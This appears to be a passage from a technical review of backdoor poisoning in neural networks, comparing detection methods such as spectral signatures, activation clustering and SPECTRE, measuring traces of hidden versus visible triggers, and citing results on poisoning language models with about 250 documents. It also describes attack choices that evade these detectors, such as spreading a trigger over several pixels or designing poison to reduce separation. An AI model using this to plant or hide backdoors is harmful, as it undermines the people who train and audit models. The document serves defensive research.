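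The condition above also assumes that the defender knows the exact means and covariances. For a finite sample, the paper raises the constant from 6 to 10 and requires on the order of (d log n)/ε images, where d here is the number of entries in φ(x) and n is the number of images. With 4,096 entries and ε = 0.05, d/ε alone is about 82,000, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 images. The theorem guarantees little about any real dataset, so it is most useful as an explanation of why the test can work.

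### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran, Li and Mądry used a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. They added 250 or 500 marked images to the target class and took the representations from a layer near the end of the network. In their main results, which cover eight attacks at both sizes, the test removed every poisoned image in 9 of the 16 runs and missed ten or fewer in all but two. After retraining, marked images received the target label at most 2.0% of the time, except for one pair of classes where the rate was about 8%. A network trained on clean data made that mistake equally often.

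The test did worst when the target was "bird", missing 57 of the 250 poisoned images. Attack success still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network, so 57 images were evidently too few to plant this backdoor again. A defender only has to find enough poisoned images to bring the number left below what the attack needs. The margin can be small, though, since Turner and colleagues made a patch attack work with about 75 images.

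Poisoned images should be harder to detect in a class whose clean images vary a lot, because σ² is larger. To check this, Tran, Li and Mądry merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class and labelled marked cars as pets. The test removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. In the reverse attack, with marked pets labelled as cars, it missed at most six.

The same test failed on raw pixels, even without the random flips and shifts that would have moved the mark around during training. The covariance formula predicts this if photographs of one class differ so much in background, pose and lighting that they hide the mark's contribution. Training amplifies the mark, for the reasons in the previous section, and the test depends on that amplification. It also depends on using the right direction, since clean and poisoned images overlapped heavily when compared by the lengths of their representations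 or by their projections on a random direction.

### Checking the theorem

The paper's statistics for two attacks, planes labelled as birds and cars labelled as cats, allow a rough check of the condition. This check assumes that 500 of the 5,500 images are poisoned, as in the paper's plots, and that the reported singular values are those of the centred matrix of representations.

For the birds, adding the poison moved the class mean by 6.194. This shift equals ε|Δ| with ε = 1/11, so Δ has a length of about 68. The largest singular value for the clean birds is 1,194. Squaring it and dividing by the number of images, 5,000, gives the largest variance in any direction, about 285, which is used as σ². The cat values in the table come from the same calculation.

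| | Planes labelled "bird" | Cars labelled "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Length of Δ | 68 | 81 |
| Squared length of Δ | 4,600 | 6,500 |
| Largest variance among honest images, σ² | 285 | 207 |
| Squared length the condition requires, 6σ²/ε | 18,800 | 13,700 |
| Variance the poison adds along Δ, ε(1 − ε) times the squared length | 384 | 539 |

The squared length of Δ is about a quarter of the requirement for the birds and half of it for the cats. The real shortfall could be larger, because σ² must also cover the poisoned images, whose variance the paper does not report. With 500 poisoned images, the test still missed at most seven in the main results for either target class. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and a small Δ does not mean the test will fail. In the two-number sketch, the squared length of Δ is also below the requirement (32 against 66), although the clouds barely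 touch.

The last row of the table explains the success better. In both attacks, the variance that the poison adds along Δ exceeds the largest natural variance of the class. The other singular values fit this explanation. In the poisoned bird class, the three largest variances are about 473, 265 and 232. For clean birds, the two largest would be 259 and 226 when scaled down to account for the 500 extra images. The poison seems to have added one new direction with the largest variance, moving the natural ones down a place.

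### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) look for two clusters instead of one direction. They compress each representation from the last hidden layer to ten numbers, then use k-means to divide each class into two clusters. K-means places two centres to minimise the total squared distance from the points to their nearest centre.

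The clustering always splits a class into two clusters, whether or not the class contains any poison, so the defender still has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. The most reliable check was to retrain the network without one of the clusters and then use it to classify the images in that cluster. The retrained network mostly gives clean images the same label they had in the training data, but it tends to classify marked stop signs as stop signs even though they were labelled as speed limits. Comparing the sizes of the two clusters takes less computation. Clean classes split no more unevenly than 70 to 30, whereas a class with 15% poison split 85 to 15.

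On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, clustering sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% for the same procedure on raw pixels. The method made no mistakes on traffic signs with 15% or 33% of the class poisoned, or on film reviews whose trigger was a nonsense signature at the end. These are large shares, and Chen, Carvalho and colleagues could not plant the traffic-sign backdoor with 10% or less.

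Their explanation is that a marked car still activates car features because the network must still distinguish ordinary cars from cats. In terms of Δ, the trigger shift does not cancel the distance already between the two classes. They also merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s, and still correctly sorted 99.9% of the images into poisoned and clean. The network never had to learn the difference between a 7 and an 8, so it presumably kept them closer to each other than to the poisoned images. The same reasoning would explain the result for pets. It makes separation likely in ordinary supervised training, but the entangled contrastive networks of the previous section show that separation is not guaranteed.

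Clustering depends on ε in much the same way as the spectral test. Separating the poisoned images from the clean ones lowers the average squared distance to a cluster centre by ε(1 − ε)|Δ|², the same quantity as before. Cutting a single bell-shaped cloud in half across its widest direction lowers it by about 0.64σ². When the first reduction is smaller than the second, plain k-means does better by splitting the clean cat images in two, and the car images end up scattered over both halves.

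Both methods remain in use. In *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026), for example, devices that train a shared model without pooling their data use both together to flag suspicious examples.

### SPECTRE: rescaling before the search

The spectral test uses only the direction of greatest spread, and that spread can easily come from normal variation among clean images. Suppose the clean images in a class have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. Poisoned images make up 5% of the class and lie 8 units away in the second direction. That is eight standard deviations, so the second direction separates the two groups almost perfectly. But the variance in that direction is only about 4, compared with 100 in the first, so the test uses the first, where the two groups look the same.

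*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found this problem under most of the attacks it tested. Its remedy is to whiten the data, or rescale it so that the clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction. In the example, the first direction then has a variance of 1 and the second still has about 4, so the poison stands out.

Whitening requires the covariance of the clean images, but the defender does not know which images are clean. Using the covariance of the whole class does not help, because it also shrinks the variance along the poisoned direction to 1. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case where this leaves every direction looking alike, so the top one is effectively random. SPECTRE instead uses a robust estimate, which a small minority of bad points cannot distort much. The estimator assumes that clean data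 are roughly bell-shaped. It finds combinations of the coordinates that vary more than such data should, drops the points responsible, and repeats.

Robust estimation needs far more images than a CIFAR-10 class has when each representation contains 4,096 numbers. SPECTRE therefore keeps only the k directions of greatest spread before estimating. The value of k must be large enough to keep the poisoned direction but small enough for an accurate estimate. No fixed value worked for every attack. With k = 100, SPECTRE removed 87% of the poison on average but only 4% in the worst case. Choosing k separately for each dataset, by a rule that does not require knowing which images are poisoned, raised the average to 98% and the worst case to 87%.

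The final score is a compromise between a point's squared length after whitening and its squared projection on the top direction. It gives more weight to directions where the whitened data still vary too much, without relying on any single one. In a test with 500 poisoned images, filtering by the top direction alone left 118 of them in the data, while filtering by the compromise score left none.

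Hayase and colleagues compared the three methods on truck pictures with one altered pixel and the label "deer". They allowed each method to remove one and a half times as many images as the attacker had added, and they helped the clustering method by specifying which cluster held more poisoned images.

| Poisoned images | ε | Attack success with no defence | Removed by spectral test | Removed by clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
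|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.1% | 94% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| 250 | 4.8% | 89% | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| 125 | 2.4% | 63% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| 62 | 1.2% | 33% | 0 | 2 | 59 |
| 31 | 0.6% | 8% | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 15 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

(Hayase and colleagues divide the number of poisoned images by the number of honest ones, so their own values of ε are slightly higher.)

Removing only some of the poisoned images can fail to stop the attack. After the spectral test removed 103 of 250 poisoned images, the trigger still worked on the retrained network 88% of the time. With 125 poisoned images, the test removed only clean images of deer, which raised the attack's success rate from 63% to 83%.

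The gap between the methods was wider for a trigger of faint stripes across the whole picture. With 500 poisoned images, the spectral test removed 19 and SPECTRE removed 493. The attacker can also spread the signature over several directions by dividing the poisoned images into groups and giving each group its own pixel, then using all the pixels together at test time. With three pixels and 250 poisoned images, the spectral test found none and SPECTRE found 241.

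In a plot by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, the poisoned images from Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack merged into the target class. Hayase and colleagues tested the attack with 125 poisoned images and one type of distortion. The spectral test removed one of them and clustering removed 17, as might be expected if the poisoned images had merged with the rest, but SPECTRE removed all 125. The two papers trained different networks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that poisoned images can look thoroughly mixed in on a plot and still differ from unpoisoned images in some direction where the unpoisoned images vary little. A silhouette score can also be low despite such a difference, because it depends on ordinary distances, which mostly reflect the directions where the images vary most.

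Hayase and colleagues tested how much the robust estimate contributes by whitening with the covariance of the whole class instead and keeping the other steps. This version still removed 203 of the 250 poisoned images in the one-pixel attack. It removed none of the 125 poisoned images carrying two kinds of stripes, while the full method removed 124.

### Poison that the tests miss

SPECTRE also fails in some cases. In runs with other pairs of classes and a three-pixel trigger, it removed one of 125 dogs labelled "cat" and none of 125 deer labelled "car". After retraining, the trigger still worked 67% and 35% of the time, respectively. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the poisoned and clean representations at an earlier layer, but they did not test this. If so, even supervised training with false labels sometimes produces the shift without leaving a separation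 that these statistics can find.

Attackers can also try to make poisoned examples hard for statistics to pick out. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020), the spectral test found none of the 100 poisoned images for eight of the ten class pairs.

A very large poisoned share causes a different kind of failure. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, stamped a small white square on 1%, 5% or 10% of all the CIFAR-10 training images and gave them the same target label, which made the target class about 9%, 33% or 50% poisoned. Tamang measured the spectral test by the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This probability fell from 0.93 to 0.81 to 0.55 as the poisoned share grew.

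Part of that decline comes from the scoring, because Tamang ranks images within each class before comparing them across classes. Even a perfect ranking of the target class would score only about 0.96, 0.85 and 0.78. The first two results are close to those ceilings, but the third falls well short, as expected from the factor (1 − 2ε) when half the class is poisoned. Clustering found 92% and 96% of the poison at the first two rates but 0% at the third, probably because Tamang's version ignores the smaller cluster if it holds more than 35% of the class. At that highest rate, the backdoor worked 97% of the time. A defender could notice the attack because the target class has doubled in size, at least in a dataset whose classes should be equally large.

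### When the poisoned share is small

Small poisoned shares are the more serious problem. The poison adds variance of ε(1 − ε)|Δ|², where ε is the poisoned share and Δ is the difference between the poisoned and clean means. This variance shrinks almost in proportion to ε, and plain k-means and the spectral test both fail when the variation among clean examples exceeds it. Whitening makes smaller shares detectable by removing that clean variation from the comparison, but SPECTRE, which uses whitening, also fails when there are too few poisoned examples. In the truck experiment, it found 30 of 31 poisoned images, but when there were only 15, it found none.

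For that attack the limit did no harm, because 15 images were too few to plant a backdoor. This is a fortunate feature of a class with 5,000 honest images, and there is no reason to expect it of larger datasets. Suppose that an attack needs a fixed number m of poisoned examples however many honest ones, n, surround them. Then ε is about m/n, and the sufficient condition becomes

|Δ|² ≥ 6σ²n/m (approximately)

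With 20 times as much clean data, Δ must be about 4.5 times as long, even though the attacker does no extra work.

Whether a backdoor takes hold in a language model seems to depend much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for the larger ones. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. In every model, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant it and 100 were not, although the largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models.

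For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If that were the value of ε in the spectral condition, the two means would have to be nearly 2,000σ apart. This figure is only illustrative, because pretraining text has no target class in which to look for outliers, the share of tokens is not the share of examples, and the condition is stricter than it needs to be. Souly and colleagues did not test any of these detectors. Models of program code are closer to the image setting, because defenders have applied the spectral test to their labelled training data. For these models, *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that every attack it studied succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poison rate of 1%.

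## Do hidden triggers leave a weaker trace than visible patches?

Hidden triggers mostly leave traces about as strong as those of visible patches, and by some measures stronger ones. Any working trigger has to raise the target class's score above the original class's, so if the trigger changes the picture only faintly, the network's earlier layers have to amplify that change.

Most of the evidence comes from Tajalli and colleagues, who measured ten attacks on the datasets CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes) and Imagenette (ten classes of larger photographs). They mainly used ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. They repeated part of the work on VGG16, an older convolutional network, and on ViT-Small, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into tiles and learns how the tiles relate.

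### How the study measures each trace

For visibility, the usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. It compares a picture with its triggered copy:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

MAX is the largest possible pixel value, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two pictures. A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and every 10 extra points mean a ten times smaller MSE. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 has an MSE of 0.00264, which gives a PSNR of 25.8.

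PSNR is a crude guide to what people notice because it averages over the whole picture, so it understates how noticeable a small bright square is. Measured by the sum of absolute pixel changes, the patch changes the picture less than WaNet or BppAttack does.

The silhouette score measures how separate the poisoned and clean examples are. Tajalli and colleagues compute it on a two-dimensional t-SNE map of the representations, and t-SNE distorts distances.

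The sliced-Wasserstein distance compares two groups of representations along a series of lines. On each line, it sorts both groups, pairs their points in order from lowest to highest, and averages the gaps. If one group falls at 1, 2 and 3 and the other at 5, 6 and 7, the distance on that line is 4. This study uses lines that help separate the classes. The distance drops almost to zero when an attack fails, even though the marked cars then remain among the other cars, far from the cats. It therefore seems to reflect how far the trigger moves images (the shift d) rather than how far they end up from honest examples of the target class (the separation Δ).

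Trigger-activated change comes from Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*. A channel's output is a grid of numbers, F_k(x) for channel k, and the measure is the average length of the change in that grid when the trigger is added:

TAC_k = average over images x of ‖F_k(x) − F_k(x with trigger)‖

Tajalli and colleagues report the largest value among the channels of the final convolutional layer. This too is a measure of shift.

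The channel Lipschitz bound needs only the weights. A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. The exact value for a channel deep in a network is hard to find, but Zheng and colleagues use an upper limit:

bound for channel k = (length of the channel's own weights) × (largest stretch of each earlier layer, multiplied together)

If two earlier layers can stretch a change by factors of at most 2 and 3, and the channel's weights have length 1.5, then the channel's output can change by at most 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9 times the size of the change to the input. A channel that responds strongly to a faint trigger should have a high limit. In a network with a patch backdoor, Zheng and colleagues found that most of the channels whose outputs changed by extreme amounts when the trigger was added also had abnormally high limits.

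### The least visible trigger and the patch

These are the results for CIFAR-10 and ResNet18 at a poison rate of 5%.

| | BadNets patch | Blend | WaNet | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 100% | 99.8% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| PSNR (higher means less visible) | 25.8 | 21.0 | 31.5 | 40.5 |
| Silhouette score | 0.507 | 0.473 | 0.382 | 0.500 |
| Sliced-Wasserstein distance | 2.01 | 2.05 | 1.83 | 1.91 |
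| Trigger-activated change | 3.90 | 3.05 | 10.7 | 8.50 |
| Channel Lipschitz bound (clean network: 6.09) | 6.59 | 6.49 | 6.33 | 9.42 |

BppAttack has by far the highest PSNR, yet its poisoned images separate about as clearly as those with the patch. Both hidden triggers also change the final layer's channels more than the patch does: BppAttack changes them 2.2 times as much, and WaNet 2.7 times.

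Tajalli and colleagues retrained these four attacks with four more random seeds to measure how much the scores vary by chance. The silhouette score typically varied by about 3%, so the gap between 0.500 and 0.507 is too small to be meaningful. Trigger-activated change varied by about 17%, far too little to explain a twofold difference. The Lipschitz bound also varied by about 17%, but its rankings of the four attacks were almost unrelated across seeds. BppAttack's 9.42 is therefore weak evidence that its backdoor is easier to find in the weights.

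The pattern holds on the other three datasets at the same poison rate:

| | Silhouette: patch | Silhouette: WaNet | Silhouette: BppAttack | Change: patch | Change: WaNet | Change: BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.511 | 0.492 | 0.527 | 7.32 | 20.9 | 16.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.295 | 0.342 | 0.433 | 21.3 | 31.1 | 32.4 |
| Imagenette | 0.588 | 0.557 | 0.607 | 15.3 | 64.0 | 59.2 |

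BppAttack has a higher silhouette score than the patch on all three, and the hidden triggers always produce the larger change in the channels. (BppAttack succeeded only 73.6% of the time on Imagenette. The other attacks in the table all exceeded 97%.)

Trigger-activated change is also an imperfect sign of a backdoor, because a warp moves edges all over the picture and even a clean network will respond to that. Tajalli and colleagues therefore also measured the change that the same trigger causes in a clean network. For each channel, they divided the backdoored network's change by the clean network's and multiplied the result by the channel's Lipschitz bound. They then averaged these values over the layer.

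On CIFAR-10 this product is 16.2 for the patch, 3.68 for Blend, 9.30 for WaNet and 21.0 for BppAttack. WaNet's product is lower than the patch's on all four datasets, while BppAttack's is higher on three. The product is not exactly comparable with the earlier figures, because it is an average over channels and they are maximums. Still, a good part of WaNet's large change is probably a network's ordinary response to a warped image, while BppAttack's change seems to come mostly from the backdoor.

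How the attacker plants the backdoor can affect the trace far more than what the trigger looks like. DFBA, another of the ten attacks, edits the weights of a trained network and confines the backdoor to one channel per layer. Its trigger is a patch with a PSNR of 25.3 on CIFAR-10, close to the 25.8 of BadNets, but its trigger-activated change is 413, about a hundred times that of BadNets. WaNet and BppAttack use special training steps, so their traces may also reflect how the backdoor was planted and not only how visible the trigger is.

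### WaNet's poisoned images split by source class

WaNet has the lowest silhouette score in the CIFAR-10 table, which suggests that its poisoned images mix more with clean ones. The score is low partly because the poisoned images form several groups based on their original class.

Suppose marked cars form a tight clump 6 units to the left of the real cats, and marked ships form another 6 units to the right. Each marked car is right next to half of the poisoned images and 12 units from the other half, so its average distance to its own group is 6. Its average distance to the cats is also 6. Its silhouette score is therefore 0, the value for thorough mixing, even though neither clump touches the cats.

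Tajalli and colleagues designed a class-specific index for this situation, adapted from an older measure called the Davies–Bouldin index. It compares the honest images of the target class with the poisoned images from one source class at a time:

index = (spread of honest images + spread of poisoned images) / (distance between their means)

The spread is the average distance of a group's members from their own mean. The final figure is the average over all source classes, and a higher value means more overlap. In the two-number sketch at the start of this report, where marked cars form a separate cluster, the index is about 0.44. It grows without limit as the two means approach each other.

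On CIFAR-10 at 5% poisoning, the index is 0.574 for the patch, 0.640 for BppAttack, 0.641 for WaNet and 0.738 for Blend. WaNet is no longer the most mixed of the four. On CIFAR-100, WaNet overlaps with the target class slightly less than the patch does.

Like the silhouette score, the index is computed from the t-SNE map. When Tajalli and colleagues recomputed it on the original 512-number representations, the new ranking of attacks agreed only moderately with the map-based ranking on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.53), but more closely on Imagenette (0.84). Small differences in either measure are therefore weak evidence, but it is harder to dismiss a hidden trigger scoring about the same as a patch on four datasets.

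### A failed attack looks quiet

If the network never learns the trigger, there is little for a defender to find, so a failed attack can look like a well-hidden backdoor. On Tiny-ImageNet, BppAttack succeeded only 4.72% of the time at a poison rate of 0.3%, compared with 98.4% at a rate of 5%. At the lower rate, the sliced-Wasserstein distance was 0.049 instead of 1.36, trigger-activated change was 10.6 instead of 32.4, and the Lipschitz bound was slightly below that of a clean network.

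The silhouette score fell much less, from 0.433 to 0.347. One likely reason is that poisoned images that stay in their own class are still far from the target class. A high score can therefore occur whether or not the backdoor works.

Backdoors that only partly work also leave a weaker trace. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained WaNet on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, its success rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. The two runs with weaker backdoors scored 5.5 and 6.6 on the product of channel response and Lipschitz bound, while the others scored between 8.9 and 9.6.

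These failures also show a drawback of hiding the trigger. On CIFAR-10, the patch worked 100% of the time with 0.3% of the data poisoned. Tajalli and colleagues raised the low poisoning rate to 2% for WaNet and BppAttack because networks have trouble learning such faint triggers from so few examples, and BppAttack still worked only 69.5% of the time. Two per cent of CIFAR-10 is 1,000 images, or about 17% of the images with the target label, compared with about 3% for the patch. A larger poisoned share helps methods such as spectral signatures, so an attacker who chooses a trigger that people can't see may have to make the poison easier to detect statistically.

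### Other networks

The comparison depends somewhat on the network. Tajalli and colleagues trained eight attacks on all three networks and, for each network, ranked them by how strong a trace they left in the representations. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. ResNet18's ranking agreed fairly well with VGG16's (τ = 0.73) but only weakly with ViT-Small's (τ = 0.35). About 87% of attack pairs came in the same order in the first comparison, and about 68% in the second.

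The transformer results provide very little evidence about hidden triggers, because the hidden triggers mostly failed. On ViT-Small, WaNet succeeded 22.1% of the time and BppAttack 3.5%, while the patch succeeded 100% of the time. The hidden triggers left faint traces, as expected. It remains open whether a hidden trigger that a transformer has properly learned would leave a trace as strong as a patch's.

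The VGG16 results are better evidence against the main result. WaNet succeeded 99.4% of the time on VGG16, but its silhouette score was 0.398, compared with 0.515 for the patch, and its sliced-Wasserstein distance was 1.98, compared with 2.78. So a hidden trigger that worked left a weaker trace than the patch, though still a substantial one. BppAttack left an even weaker trace on VGG16, but it succeeded only 59.5% of the time.

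### Does visibility predict the trace at all?

The four attacks in the first table could be unrepresentative, so this comparison covers all ten. Tajalli and colleagues treated each combination of dataset, attack and poison rate as one case, which gave them 76 backdoored ResNet18 models. They calculated rank correlations between the measures, with each measure arranged so that a larger value means a stronger trace. A correlation of +1 means that two measures rank the models in the same order, and −1 means the opposite order.

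| Measures compared | Average rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Two measures of the input | +0.66 | 0.43 to 0.80 |
| Two measures of the representations | +0.57 | 0.42 to 0.65 |
| Two measures of the channels and weights | +0.27 | −0.04 to 0.52 |
| Input and representations | −0.11 | −0.41 to 0.24 |
| Input and channels or weights | −0.24 | −0.41 to 0.07 |
| Representations and channels or weights | +0.35 | 0.20 to 0.49 |

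Models with the same attack are not independent, so the sample is effectively only ten attacks, and the intervals account for this.

The correlations between the input and the other two places are slightly negative, but they would be clearly positive if hidden triggers left weaker traces. Tajalli and colleagues emphasise the negative sign and describe a trade-off between visible and internal traces. However, both intervals include zero, so it is safer to conclude that a trigger's visibility barely predicts how strong its internal trace will be.

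Total pixel change does show a clear negative relation with the product that combines channel response with the Lipschitz bound. Part of this relation probably comes from how the product is calculated, because it divides by how much the trigger disturbs a clean network, and a large visible change disturbs one a lot.

The low agreement among the channel and weight measures doesn't contradict the strong correlation that Zheng and colleagues found between trigger-activated change and the Lipschitz bound. They compared channels within one network, while Tajalli and colleagues compared the most extreme channels of different networks. Two measures can pick out the same suspicious channels in each network and still disagree about which network is the most suspicious.

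An attacker can hide a trigger from human viewers with little loss of attack success. BppAttack had the faintest input traces and could still succeed nearly every time. Weak traces inside the network came with a larger loss. In the model with the faintest trace in its representations, the attack succeeded only 41.6% of the time, and the attacks that came close to 100% tended to leave stronger traces in both the representations and the weights.

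Tajalli and colleagues also ran ten defences on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette and compared the outcomes with the measured traces, adjusting for the dataset and for how well each attack had worked before the defence. The associations were strongest when a defence looked for the kind of trace being measured. The results of detectors that examine representations were associated with the representation measures, and the results of methods that prune channels were associated with the channel and weight measures. No single measure predicted the results of every defence. Making a trigger invisible should therefore help an attacker mainly against people and defences that examine the input.

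### Attacks designed to reduce separation

Attackers can deliberately reduce separation. One attack designed to do this, Adap-Patch, has a silhouette score of 0.05 and a 92.2% success rate on CIFAR-10 at 0.3% poisoning. Tajalli and colleagues trained it 15 times across three target classes, and its silhouette score stayed between 0.02 and 0.20. By comparison, the lowest score in 28 runs of the patch, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack was 0.37.

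Adap-Patch still leaves a trace in the other measures. Its sliced-Wasserstein distance is 1.91, compared with 2.54 for the BadNets patch at the same poison rate, and its trigger-activated change is 3.94, compared with 8.03. Both values are well above zero, as expected if the features shift without separating.

The network backdoored with this trigger has a Lipschitz bound of 9.91, compared with 6.09 for a clean network and 7.99 for one backdoored with the patch. This measure varies so much between seeds that the excess over a clean network is suggestive at most. The trigger is easier to see than a BadNets patch, with a PSNR of 18.2 at test time. A defender who inspects the inputs might catch it even if the clusters look normal.

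Grond, a clean-label attack, has the opposite profile. It was designed to leave a small trace in the weights, and its Lipschitz bound at 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10 is 3.60, well below the clean network's. But its silhouette score is 0.435, not far below the patch's. No attack in the study left a fainter trace than every other attack in the input, the representations and the weights at once. This held when Tajalli and colleagues excluded models with success rates below 60%, and again when they excluded those below 80%.

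### Other studies

Liu, Zhang and colleagues used a different method and reached a stronger conclusion, that the visible patch blends into the network better than hidden triggers do. They used mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity tells you about another. They estimated it between the last hidden layer and the input picture, and between that layer and the network's prediction. Their stealth score is the gap between the target class and the other classes on these two quantities, averaged over training. A low score means that the target class looks normal.

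With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the patch scored 0.282, WaNet 0.400, Blend 0.444 and FTrojan 0.550. FTrojan, which had the worst score, is also the least visible trigger. It hides in the image's frequency content and has a PSNR above 40. The patch also scored lower than WaNet and Blend on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. With only 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the patch scored 0.480 and WaNet 0.537, a smaller gap than at 10%.

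This agrees with Tajalli and colleagues that a trigger people can't see is not necessarily hidden inside the network, but it is less convincing as evidence that patches are better hidden. The patch's advantage over WaNet comes entirely from the information about the prediction, where the patch differs from normal by 0.174 and WaNet by 0.473. WaNet is slightly closer to normal on the information about the input. A class can also have ordinary information scores and still contain a separate group, like the patch's cluster in the same paper's t-SNE plots.

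Liu, Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker who can poison the data but knows nothing about the training process. If they planted WaNet under that restriction, special training steps cannot explain why it scored worse than the patch.

For each class, *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* finds the shortest single shift that would give every clean picture in a small reference set that class's label. Backdoor training tends to bring the target class's boundary closer to the clean data, so the shift for that class should be unusually short. The paper measures each length in standard deviations from the average over all classes.

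On CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, the target class scored −2.35 for the patch and −2.91 for WaNet, while the most extreme class of a clean network scored −1.48. With ten classes the score cannot go below −3, so WaNet had little room to score lower. The difference was larger on a traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes, where the patch scored −2.77 and WaNet −3.88. LIRA, which uses a learned trigger too faint to notice, also stood out slightly more than the patch on both datasets. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIRA stood out less than the patch, at −4.18 against the patch's −6.39, but still scored far below the clean network's −2.45.

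A large average effect is of limited use to a defender unless the trigger pushes different pictures in a similar direction. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, tested this on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs with seven attacks, including the patch, Blend, WaNet and BppAttack. They averaged the trigger shift over 100 pairs of clean and triggered pictures, then subtracted that average from the internal representations of triggered pictures. This would have repaired few predictions if the shifts had little in common, but every attack had at least one layer where it restored most of the true labels. In more than half of the combinations of attack, dataset and network, accuracy on triggered pictures came within about one percentage point of accuracy on clean ones. Even a warp spread over the whole image therefore shifts the representations of different pictures in much the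 same direction, although the layer where the subtraction works best depends on the attack.

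## Where in a network are hidden and visible triggers represented?

In vision transformers, information about a hidden trigger reaches the part of the network that determines the label at an earlier layer than information about a visible trigger does. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence, having followed the average trigger shift from layer to layer. The hidden triggers worked on many of the models in this study, although they mostly failed on the transformer that Tajalli and colleagues trained. The pattern is less orderly in convolutional networks.

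### The [CLS] token and the backdoor direction

A vision transformer turns each tile of the picture into a token, a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer. (Researchers call the tiles patches, but they are unrelated to patch triggers.) An extra token, written [CLS], does not correspond to any tile. It gathers information from the other tokens, and the final linear layer computes the label from it alone. The final value of the [CLS] token therefore serves as φ(x).

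Each layer has two steps. An attention step moves information between tokens, and then a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. Both steps add their output to the numbers that represent the token instead of replacing them. This running total is called the residual stream, and it allows what an early layer adds to pass straight through to the end.

Karayalçin and colleagues used backdoored models from BackdoorBench, a public collection. All were ViT-B-16 transformers, which have 12 layers and divide each image into tiles 16 pixels wide. They were trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Besides the patch, Blend, WaNet, SSBA and BppAttack, the study includes TrojanNN, whose fixed pattern covers part of the image, and Input-Aware, which generates a different visible pattern for each image. Some attacks were unavailable for some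 datasets.

They computed the backdoor direction r_l at each layer l, once for the [CLS] token alone and once for all the tokens joined into one list. The first version shows what has reached the [CLS] token, while the second also picks up trigger information still in the tiles.

### Does the direction cause the backdoor?

Karayalçin and colleagues tested in two ways whether the change along r_l causes the wrong label.

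In the first test, called steering, they added r_l to the activations of clean images to see whether the model would assign the target label, and subtracted it from the activations of triggered images to see whether the model would return to the true label. For each model, they reported results from the layer where the combined effect rose most over the previous layer. Across 33 models, adding the all-token direction gave clean images the target label 93.7% of the time, and subtracting it restored the true label for 53.8% of triggered images. The corresponding rates for the [CLS] direction alone were 67.6% and 21.3%. They did not tune the steering strength, so better results may be possible.

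In the second test, they changed the weights so that no layer could write along the direction. If r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, each matrix W that adds something to the residual stream becomes

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

Suppose r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and a layer would have added (5, 10) to a token. The component along r̂ has length 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Subtracting 11 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−1.6, 1.2), which is perpendicular to r̂. The layer can still add any vector perpendicular to r̂.

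| | Models | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Triggered images given their true label after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 93.9% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 15.9% | 78.6% | 78.0% | 51.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 1.3% | 70.7% | 70.4% | 56.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 6.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 64.7% |

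The averages cover only models whose backdoor originally worked at least 90% of the time. Blend on CIFAR-100 is the one exception to the pattern. At a 5% poison rate, its success rate fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%, while every other attack dropped below 5%, so Blend accounts for most of the 15.9% in the table. It is unclear why the procedure failed to remove Blend on CIFAR-100, since it did so on CIFAR-10.

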